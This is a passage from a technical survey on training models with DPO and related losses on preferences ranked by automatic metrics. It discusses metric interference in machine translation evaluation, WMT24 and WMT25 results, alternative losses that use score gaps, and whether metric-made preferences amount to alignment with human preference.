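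$$\hat q=M\big(x,\,h(x),\,r\big)$$

If a metric $M'$ influenced the translation, the score becomes

$$\hat q=M\big(x,\,h(x;M'),\,r\big)$$

The evaluation is distorted if $M$ and $M'$ are the same metric or make similar mistakes. In the earlier example of 16 candidates, half of the top candidate's average score of 2.50 was metric error, so evaluating with the same metric gives twice the real gain. A second metric with unrelated errors would give the correct average, 1.25. But if the two metrics' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the second gives an average of $0.75\times2.50$, or about 1.88, and half of the exaggeration remains. Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT, another learned metric.

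They distinguish direct interference, where a metric is used to choose among outputs when the model is in use, from indirect interference, where the metric affects the model's weights. Preference training is the indirect kind. They expect direct interference to distort evaluation more, but they tested only one method of each kind, and neither was preference training.

### Choosing translations with COMET

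The direct method was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a relative of best-of-n. A 7-billion-parameter translation model generated 20 candidates per sentence. A metric then scored each candidate with the other candidates standing in for the human reference, and the candidate with the highest average won. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| Metric used to choose | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
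|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |

COMET, BLEURT, XCOMET and MetricX are learned metrics. chrF uses a fixed rule that counts the short character sequences a translation shares with the human reference.

Choosing preferences with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. A developer who evaluated with XCOMET or MetricX instead would also have seen an improvement. BLEURT fell slightly, but in the other three translation directions all the learned metrics moved the same way.

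The averages can't show whether chrF or the learned metrics were right, so Pombal and colleagues compared individual sentences. They used a larger model as a control because its improvement did not come from a metric. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. With COMET selection, that figure was about 63%, and on roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. BLEURT selection caused a similar but weaker shift, so COMET scores were inflated even when COMET was not used for selection.

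Comparing automatic scores with human ratings showed a similar distortion. At WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

Indirect interference was milder. For each metric, Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translation examples selected with that metric from 10 million. Each metric scored the model trained on its own selected data highest, but by most metrics, selected data still beat random data. Selection with CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, even raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. The metrics could therefore show that filtering helped, but not which metric was best for filtering.

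DPO on metric-ranked pairs uses the metric to choose specific outputs, as MBR does, but the metric affects later translations only through the model's weights, as in data filtering.

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which estimates the COMET score that a translation would have received without interference. They took translations from a system that had not used COMET and scored them with COMET and four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. For a system tuned with COMET, they use this prediction instead of the actual COMET score. The method requires no human ratings, but three of the four inputs are learned metrics that may be inflated too.

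They tested the method on the WMT24 system that used COMET, comparing it with its competitors in 11 language pairs. Their measure of accuracy compares statistical confidence. For each pair of systems, it takes the p-value for the hypothesis that people prefer the first system and the p-value for the hypothesis that the metric does, and subtracts the difference from 1:

| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
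|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust made almost no difference overall but helped slightly against the strongest competitors (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). COMET was at least as accurate as the metrics a careful developer would have switched to, even though COMET had chosen the translations.

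A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656. This was the best result among 18 versions on the same test data, so its advantage may shrink on new data.

### DPO on MT-Pref

Agrawal and colleagues provide the missing case of preference training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on MT-Pref, whose pairs come from the average of two sizes of XCOMET, and evaluated it with the smaller of the two, among other metrics. These are averages for English into German, Russian and Chinese:

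| Training | chrF | COMET | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 85.32 | 1.78 |
| Imitation of chosen translations | 53.29 | 84.26 | 85.11 | 1.92 |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 86.14 | 1.44 |
| DPO plus imitation | 52.42 | 84.99 | 86.37 | 1.58 |

With plain DPO, XCOMET and MetricX improved while chrF fell by 2.35 points, the same pattern as with COMET selection. One explanation is that the translations got worse in a way the learned metrics did not detect. Agrawal and colleagues found that DPO had lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected translations, which they blame for a loss of quality. Adding an imitation term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen translation, restored chrF and raised XCOMET further. They also cite a rule of thumb that when two systems differ by 2.4 chrF points, the chrF ranking matches human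 preference 87% of the time.

The other explanation is that the translations only moved away from the wording of the reference. A good paraphrase loses chrF points, and chrF was by far the least accurate metric in the WMT24 comparison.

ALMA-13B-R, an earlier model trained on metric-made preferences, shows how misleading both kinds of metric can be. Out of English, its chrF was 47.57, compared with 60.43 for Google Translate, but its MetricX score was better, at 1.30 compared with 1.55. The English-German linguist whose ratings helped Agrawal and colleagues choose their metric gave ALMA-13B-R an average of 84.96 and Google Translate 86.87, which is not a significant difference. The large chrF gap was therefore a poor guide to German quality. Into English, MetricX again slightly favoured ALMA-13B-R, while the linguist for Chinese-English rated Google Translate 14 points higher. (The metric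 scores are averages over three languages, so these comparisons are rough.)

No one rated the DPO model's own translations, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their results need human evaluation. The fall in chrF is a good reason to do that evaluation, but it does not prove damage.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 competition, WMT25, tested many systems with both metrics and people. For most languages, the organisers combined five scores into one number, AutoRank, which runs from 1 for the best system to the number of systems for the worst. Three of the scores came from XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, and two from language models acting as judges. Before the human results came out, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some teams had optimised their systems for these metrics. They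 added that combining several metrics only partly solves the problem, because learned metrics correlate with one another and some teams had used a language-model judge as a reward.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, is the clearest example. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, trained it with GRPO on this reward:

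$$r=0.2\,\text{BLEU}+0.4\,\text{XCOMET}+0.4\,\text{DeepSeek}$$

BLEU measures word overlap with a reference, and the reward's last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. Most of the reward therefore came from the same kinds of metric that AutoRank uses. A second model, trained on the same reward, then selected from or combined five candidate translations.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, but people placed it in a tie for first in only two, English-Italian and English-Korean. The table shows some of its results from English. A range of ranks means that the ratings could not separate the systems, and human translators count as a competitor:

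| Into | AutoRank | Human rank | Human score (0–100) | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

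The metrics mostly overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it was still a good model, the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. Egyptian Arabic is different, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and some metrics aren't given the target language or dialect. Systems with no known metric tuning failed there too, so interference can't fully explain the failures.

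Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may explain the gap between the two rankings. Zheng and colleagues report only automatic scores and treat the AutoRank of 1.0 as evidence of superior quality. Without human ratings of the model from before GRPO, it is unclear whether GRPO made the translations better or worse for readers.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Command A, a general language model from Cohere, and CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. People rated both in eight language pairs. Six of them used the same 100-point scale and gave usable translations:

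| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English-Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech-Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English-Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech-German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English-Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

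AutoRank improved in all eight pairs. CommandA-WMT's human rank was clearly better in the first three pairs in the table and clearly worse in the last two. In English-Italian and the two pairs not shown, Korean and Maasai, the ranks overlapped. The changes as a whole therefore often helped readers, but the automatic scores did not show which two pairs got worse. Because CommandA-WMT changed several things at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

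Among other systems that used metrics, people rated some worse than their automatic scores suggested and others better. Laniqo, which re-ranked its translations with metrics, had a better AutoRank than Claude 4 in English-Italian (7.6 compared with 8.4, where lower is better), but people gave it 53.4 points and Claude 4 72.1. Algharb, which combined preference tuning with metric-based selection, had an AutoRank of 4.2 in English-Chinese, but people ranked it first.

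AutoRank also determined which systems people rated, because the organisers could not afford to evaluate all of them. A system with good translations but poor metric scores might never have reached the annotators.

### When people confirm the improvement

Li and colleagues, who trained a model to translate with or without the surrounding text, also compared the trained model with its starting point. Annotators scored translations of 200 English-Spanish test items without knowing which system had produced them:

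| Input | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 73.83 | 73.89 |
| Sentence with context | 73.44 | 74.34 |

The trained model scored higher in both settings, so the preferences made from automatic metrics did no visible harm. The BLEU gain of about 0.6 points in English-Spanish supports this, because the training pairs were ranked with COMET, not BLEU.

Li and colleagues describe the human scores as a real gain in quality, but the evidence is thin. The differences are 0.06 and 0.90 points out of 100, and they report no significance test. If the two systems' scores typically differed by 10 points on a single item, the standard error for 200 items would be about 0.7 points, and even the larger gain could be chance. When GPT-5 judged a different sample of 1,200 sentences, the gains were 1.99 and 1.58 points. GPT-5 may therefore have exaggerated the improvement,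 even though it had no role in training.

The training loss also contained an imitation term, as did the loss for the version of DPO that kept its chrF score on MT-Pref. The result is therefore encouraging for metric-made preferences, but it gives little evidence about plain DPO.

### Checks that would reveal harm

The most direct check is a blind comparison in which people choose between outputs from the model before and after training, shown in random order. If people truly prefer the trained model 55% of the time, the test needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 comparisons, the true preference would have to be about 60% for the same chance of detection.

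WMT25 made its budget go further by rating only the half of the test material on which the systems' translations differed most. A developer could also add sentences on which the training metric rose and another metric fell, because Pombal and colleagues found the distortion concentrated there. Those sentences need separate analysis because they would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary text.

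Human ratings need checking too. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators who rated the same English-Chinese material was only 0.23. A second look at the Serbian ratings found that annotators missed obviously incorrect words and sometimes marked every word as an error because the text was in Latin rather than Cyrillic script. These problems are easier to find when annotators have clear instructions about choices such as script, and when they all rate some of the same items.

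Between human tests, a metric of a different kind can help detect damage. For translation, this could be chrF, together with a program that identifies the output language. Neither is a good measure of overall quality, but they do not share all the weaknesses of a learned metric. A further check follows from MintAdjust. If the COMET score rises much more than the other metrics would predict, part of the gain may be interference.

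Developers should also score new outputs from every checkpoint and plot the results against KL divergence, as studies of overoptimization do. They can estimate the divergence by sampling outputs $y_i$ from the trained model for $N$ prompts $x_i$ and averaging the log-ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The outputs must be new samples because DPO can make the outputs in its training pairs less likely while the model moves far from the reference policy. Plotting against KL divergence instead of training steps also makes runs with different values of $\beta$ easier to compare.

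The plot should include both the training metric and the alarm metric. If both fall, the model is probably collapsing, as the DNSMOS-trained speech model did with $\beta=0.3$. If the training metric rises while the alarm metric falls, people should compare the starting model, the checkpoint where the alarm metric peaked and the final checkpoint. If they prefer the peak checkpoint to the final one, training went on too long, even though the training metric kept rising.

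## Training methods that keep the size of the score gap

A developer who scores every checkpoint to look for damage already has the kind of scores that DPO doesn't use. Several newer losses use the size of the score gap, and most of them differ only slightly from DPO.

### Putting the gap into the loss

Write $g$ for a pair's score gap and $m$ for its implicit margin. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the margin:

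$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}}=-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha f(g)$$

The function $f$ increases with the score gap, and $\alpha$ scales the offset. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain DPO. A positive offset keeps the gradient large until the margin has grown past $\Delta$. If one output always wins, the optimal margin is still infinite, as in DPO, so the offset is not a target for the margin.

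In most of their experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. The loss then simplifies to

$$\log\big(1+g\,e^{-m}\big)$$

For gaps below 1 the logarithm is negative, so this version reduces the influence of pairs with small gaps instead of requiring an extra margin. At the start of training, a pair with gap $g$ has a gradient weight of $g/(1+g)$, compared with 0.5 for every pair under DPO.

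A second approach makes the gap itself the target. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train the model so that each implicit margin matches the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}}=(m-g)^2$$

REBEL works in rounds and measures each margin against the model from the previous round. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the same loss with a fixed reference policy. They prove that if the training pairs cover every possible output, the policy that minimises this loss is the one that maximises the RLHF objective for those scores.

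Soft labels are a third approach. They use the average loss that randomly drawn labels would produce, without the noise of drawing them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $p=\sigma(g/T)$, and the temperature $T$ converts score points into strength of preference. The minimum is at $m=g/T$.

Here are the offset and regression losses applied to outputs A, B and C, with scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20:

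| Pair | Score gap | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, regression | Starting weight, DPO | Starting weight, log offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| B over C | 0.69 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A over C | 0.70 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The three regression targets are consistent, because 0.01 plus 0.69 is 0.70. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the policy that matches them gives A a probability of 52.5%, B 47.5% and C 0.05%. DPO's ideal policy gives A all the probability. The log offset has the same infinite margins as DPO, but at the start of training the near-tie between A and B has about one fortieth of the influence of each of the other two pairs.

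If the pipeline keeps only the best and worst outputs, regression has a single target, a margin of 0.70 between A and C. Training can still reach that margin by lowering the probabilities of both outputs, as with DPO.

### Targets for single outputs

A loss can prevent this by setting a target for each output separately. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, propose two losses for $K$ scored outputs. Both begin by turning the scores into weights that add up to 1:

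$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The first loss, InfoNCA, extends soft labels from two outputs to $K$. With two outputs and $T$ close to zero, it becomes DPO. It compares outputs only with one another, so it shares DPO's tendency to make all of them less likely. The second loss, NCA, looks at each output's own implicit reward $u_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(u_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-u_i)\Big]$$

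The first term pushes $u_i$ up and the second pushes it down. They balance at $u_i=\log(Kw_i)$, so an output should become more likely if its weight is above average and less likely if it is below. With $T=0.1$, the target values of $u_i$ are 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and −6.5 for C. In the experiments, NCA kept the chosen outputs from losing probability.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate the constant $Z(x)$ that cancels in DPO, so that each output has its own target, equal to its score minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is very hard to estimate from samples because it is the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over outputs from the reference policy, where $s$ is the score, and a few rare high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed scores and $\beta=0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

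Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. For a continuous metric, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ has an exact value:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The loss needs no pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\big(q-\beta\log Z-u\big)^2$$

Suppose a developer samples 20 reference outputs, of which 18 score at most 0.90, 17 at most 0.89 and 4 at most 0.20. The quantiles of A, B and C are then 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. With $\beta=0.1$, the targets multiply A's probability by 3.7, B's by 2.2 and C's by 0.003. No output's probability can increase by more than a factor of about 10, or $1/\beta$.

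Like IPO, QRPO works with quantiles and does not keep the metric's units. It keeps an output's rank among everything the model might have produced. QRPO can raise the probability of both outputs in a pair if both are good, or lower both if both are bad, whereas DPO always pushes their probabilities apart.

### Does keeping the gap improve results?

The cleanest evidence for keeping the score gap comes from the REBEL experiments on summarising Reddit posts. Gao, Chang and colleagues compared REBEL with an online version of DPO. Both methods used the same reward model and sampled new outputs during training, but REBEL's loss used the score gap and DPO's used only the order. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 55.1% of the time with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.2% for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%.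 REBEL ended slightly further from the starting model than DPO did.

Their second comparison used the best and worst of five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After one round on the same data, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%. Without the length correction the two were almost equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%.

Matrenok and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison, with 225 trained models for each method. They included SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length and uses no reference policy. A single reward model scored all the chat data, and DPO and SimPO saw only the order of its scores. For programming problems from LeetCode, the score was the share of tests that a program passed. The chat results below are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, and the last row is the average share of tests passed:

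| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

Of the four methods, only REBEL uses the raw score gap, and it never clearly beat DPO. QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, but SimPO, which doesn't use score gaps, was close behind it in chat.

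QRPO's chat results also depend little on fine differences in score. The Magpie-Air models used one reference output per prompt, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the training output scored at least as high as that reference and 0 otherwise. The UltraFeedback models used three reference outputs per prompt. This suggests that whether an output is better than the model's usual outputs matters more than how much better it is. However, using more reference outputs did improve the results when the training outputs came from the reference policy.

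REBEL and QRPO did have one advantage, less length bias. In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO gave longer answers higher implicit rewards, while REBEL and QRPO showed little of this trend. The reward model's developers had trained it to counteract length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that ranking loses some of this correction. That is plausible if longer answers tend to win by small margins, because DPO treats small wins the same as large ones.

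Other experiments change both the use of the score gap and the number of responses used in training. Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with two methods, InfoNCA and NCA, on four scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave InfoNCA 7.63 out of 10 and NCA 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO trained on one pair per prompt. In direct comparisons with that DPO model, InfoNCA won 56.9% and NCA 59.4%. But DPO trained on three pairs per prompt won 58.1% against the same model, so much of the advantage in these comparisons may come from using more of the responses.

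Fisch and colleagues tested whether regression resists biased labels. They treated one reward model's scores as true quality and selected 30,000 summary pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. They trained a second reward model on each selection and used its score gaps as the regression targets. Regression beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time or more than 60% of the time. On helpfulness questions with no added bias, regression and DPO each won 48.2% of direct comparisons.

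The second reward model was trained on the same labels as DPO, so its gaps contained no outside measurement of quality. The benefit must have come from pooling many pairs or from having finite targets. IPO also has finite targets, but it uses the same one for every pair, so regression's lead over IPO suggests that varied targets help. A stricter test would shuffle the score gaps among pairs while keeping every winner the same. If a model trained on the shuffled gaps did just as well, then matching each pair to its own gap size would not have helped.

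Offset DPO's results are favourable but come from small experiments. For summaries with human quality scores, Amini and colleagues compared it with DPO at five sampling temperatures, using 100 prompts, and offset DPO won between 48% and 62% of the time. In an experiment that steered film reviews toward positive sentiment with 5,000 pairs, it gave the best available trade-offs between the classifier's score and KL divergence. Those trade-offs depended on the choice of $f$. The log offset reached a score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the unscaled gap needed a divergence of about 1. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the right scaling can depend on the task.

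### Arbitrary units and inflated scores

DPO works the same way whether a script records word error rate as 0.05 or as 5%. With regression, switching from fractions to percentages makes every target 100 times larger, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 100, so a $\beta$ that suits one metric may not suit another. Quantiles avoid this problem, so QRPO's $\beta$ can carry over between metrics.

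Even with fixed units, equal gaps can mean different things. One misheard word adds 0.2 to the word error rate of a five-word sentence but only 0.02 for a fifty-word sentence, so regression trains the model toward a margin ten times as large for the shorter sentence. The share of tests passed has a similar problem. Going from one test passed out of ten to three leaves a program broken, yet that gap is twice as large as the gap between nine and ten, which may separate a broken program from a correct one. This could be one reason REBEL did worse than DPO on LeetCode.

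Rescaling the scores for each prompt removes some of these differences, but it also magnifies metric error when the candidates are nearly tied.

An inflated score also does more damage when the training method uses the size of the score gap. If the metric mistakenly gives C a score of 9.0, C beats A by 8.1, and every method trains on a wrong label. DPO initially gives this pair the same weight as any other, but regression gives it a target margin of 8.1 instead of 0.70, which makes its initial gradient about 12 times as strong as that of the correct A–C pair.

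The other losses limit the damage. An offset can at most double a pair's starting weight under DPO, although a large offset keeps the weight high for longer. With soft labels, the starting weight never exceeds DPO's. QRPO treats C as the best output for its prompt, but C's probability still cannot grow by more than a factor of about $1/\beta$. If a metric has heavy-tailed errors, a developer who uses regression should at least cap the score gaps.

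### When a pipeline adds several metrics

Scale matters even more when a pipeline adds metrics together, because the metric with the largest spread controls the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse this for GRPO, which adds the $K$ metrics first and normalises the sum:

$$A=\frac{\sum_i s_i-\operatorname{mean}\big(\sum_i s_i\big)}{\operatorname{std}\big(\sum_i s_i\big)}$$

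The advantage $A$ sets how strongly training reinforces an output. If two uncorrelated metrics have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. MO-GRPO normalises each metric before adding:

$$A^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s_i)}{\operatorname{std}(s_i)}$$

Both correlations are then 0.71, whatever the original units.

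One test of the difference used English-to-Chinese translation with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two metrics were BLEURT, which measures accuracy, and a readability score. The readability score varied more, and text could score well on it without being in Chinese.

| Training | Output not in Chinese | After adding a language penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

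With ordinary GRPO, the model mostly stopped translating into Chinese. GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the untrained model's only 33.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO. Adding a penalty that gave any output in the wrong language a very bad readability score closed most of this difference. GPT-4o-mini then preferred GRPO's output 71.5% of the time and MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

Separate normalisation therefore stopped the readability metric from outweighing BLEURT, but the readability metric still rewarded English text. If BLEURT had also rewarded English text, giving the two metrics equal influence would not have helped. Ichihara and colleagues note that equal influence can also be the wrong choice when one metric is less reliable or one goal matters more.

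If the pipeline adds the metrics together before ranking the outputs, the metric with the larger spread still determines most of the order. To prevent this, the developer has to rescale the metrics before adding them, or rank the outputs on each metric separately.

### A few grades instead of a number

Grades such as "about equal", "better" and "much better" keep more information than a bare ranking but less than a raw score gap. Human annotators sometimes supply them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways developers have used such grades, all with numbers chosen by hand. Llama 2's developers tried required margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Another team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, and a third used soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

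Their own method learns the boundaries between grades while it trains a reward model. If $d$ is the difference between two responses' rewards and $\zeta_k$ is the boundary above grade $k$, then

$$P(\text{grade}\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-d)$$

A middle grade is most likely when the difference $d$ is halfway between the grade's two boundaries, so each middle grade has a finite target. "About equal" pulls $d$ toward zero when its boundaries are symmetric around zero. The top grade has no upper boundary, and its loss is $-\log\sigma(d-\zeta_{\text{top}})$, which has the form of the DPO loss with a learned offset.

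A metric pipeline could convert score gaps into grades. If it labelled gaps below 0.05 "about equal" and gaps above 0.3 "much better", A and B would count as tied, and both would be graded much better than C. An error that raised a gap from 0.7 to 8.1 would not change the grade, because both values are above 0.3. The developer would still have to choose the cut-offs, but would no longer have to decide how much more the top grade should count.

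The benefit over fixed numbers is modest so far. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models on two sets of graded human preferences and tested them on two benchmarks. The main version of their method had a higher average than all three hand-tuned rules in seven of the twelve comparisons. It was robust to shifting the labels by one grade, because the learned boundaries could move too. They also report that its ranking errors were on average 87% smaller than those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but this is hard to interpret because the two models' rewards may not be on the same scale.

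*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades each response as good, normal or bad. These grades show whether both responses in a pair are poor, which even an exact score gap does not. The reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating, and the grades determine which part of the scale it should use. Adding the grades raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes. Both studies tested reward models, so it is unclear how much a policy would gain from training on grades made from metrics.

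### When the gap is information

The score gap can still be useful when it contains random error. If quality accounts for the same share of the gap on every prompt, the error only rescales the targets, and a different $\beta$ can correct for it.

A metric usually ranks a smaller share of pairs correctly when the candidates are similar. The share can also fall at the largest gaps if glitches or a shared bias cause the extreme scores. With a pass-or-fail metric, all pairs with different scores have the same gap, so its size adds no information.

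A developer can check whether the size of the score gap is informative by having people compare a few hundred pairs and sorting the results by gap. If people agree with the metric 55% of the time at small gaps and 90% at large ones, the size is informative. The developer can also use these percentages to scale the gap, since 90% agreement corresponds to a log-odds margin of about 2.2. If agreement stays near 70% at every gap, the size adds no information to the order, and plain ranking loses little. If agreement rises and then drops at the largest gaps, the developer should cap the gaps or use grades, and inspect the highest-scoring outputs before training on them.

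## Whether this counts as alignment to human preference

Papers often describe DPO as a way to align a model with human preferences. This can mean that the training data record what people prefer or that people prefer the trained model's outputs, and either can be true without the other. In the Korean speech study, people labelled the DPO pairs, but listeners rated two of the three resulting models below the starting model. CosyVoice2's naturalness ratings rose after training on transcription scores that involved no human choices.

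### Nobody chose between the outputs

Suppose a script compares pairs of answers by length and marks the shorter one as chosen. The dataset has the same format as human preference data, and DPO trains on it in the same way. Few people would say that the resulting model, which writes short answers, is aligned to human preference. By this reasoning, a model trained on COMET rankings is also fitted to a metric, though a better one than length, and "preference" describes only the format of the data.

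Gehrmann recounts that, years before DPO, researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise translation and summarisation models directly for metric scores. Those metrics counted words shared with a reference text, and some models learned to write text that scored well but wasn't fluent. Ranking outputs by score and training with DPO changes the loss, but it adds no information about what people want.

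If "alignment to human preference" requires a person to have judged the outputs used in training, then training on metric-ranked preferences doesn't count, but neither does most RLHF, because the reward model scores new outputs that nobody has judged.

### Preference by proxy

Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models are both meant to model human preferences about output quality. COMET is trained on human ratings, so perhaps it can substitute for the raters if a reward model can substitute for the people whose choices it was trained on.

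This argument holds for some metrics but not others. A speech recogniser learns from transcripts, and programmers write unit tests from their idea of what the code should do, so neither is a model of people's preferences between outputs. COMET did learn from human judgements, but these recorded how much editing a translation needed or how serious its errors were. A reader might still prefer a translation with one more minor error because it sounds more natural.

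A metric trained on listeners' ratings can still be a bad training target. DNSMOS predicts these ratings, but Berdoz and colleagues found that listeners liked speech from the DNSMOS-trained model less than speech from the model without that training. WavLM learned from natural speech without any ratings, yet ranking by WavLM similarity gave Peng and colleagues their best result.

Agreement between automatic judges is also weak evidence that they agree with people. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles and compared the answers with human judgements of 7,793 summaries. None matched the human answer more than 74% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters agreed with one another (73%). The two models probably relied on similar features of the text, different from the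 ones people used.

Gehrmann recommends that research on metrics and research on reward models share methods but stay separate, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. He also points out that developers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models, but pay little attention to which metrics they use. A reward model may therefore be further removed from human judgement than its name suggests.

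### Checking the outputs that the model now produces

A developer could justify the phrase "alignment to human preference" by showing that the metric's labels agree with people's choices. However, that agreement can change during training, because the model starts to produce different outputs.

In the earlier glitch example, a rare fault that the metric scores very highly takes over within three rounds of training. Suppose people check the best-versus-worst pairs in each round:

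| Round | Chosen outputs with the glitch | Labels that people would reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | almost none |
| 2 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% |

In the first round, even a glitched output is better than the worst of 16 ordinary ones, so people agree with the metric's ranking of nearly every pair. By the second round, the ordinary outputs have improved and the glitched ones haven't, so every glitched winner is worse than the output it beat. A developer who measured agreement only once, before training, would report agreement close to 100%.

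The check therefore has to include outputs from the trained model, and because of metric interference, a second automatic metric can't replace the people.

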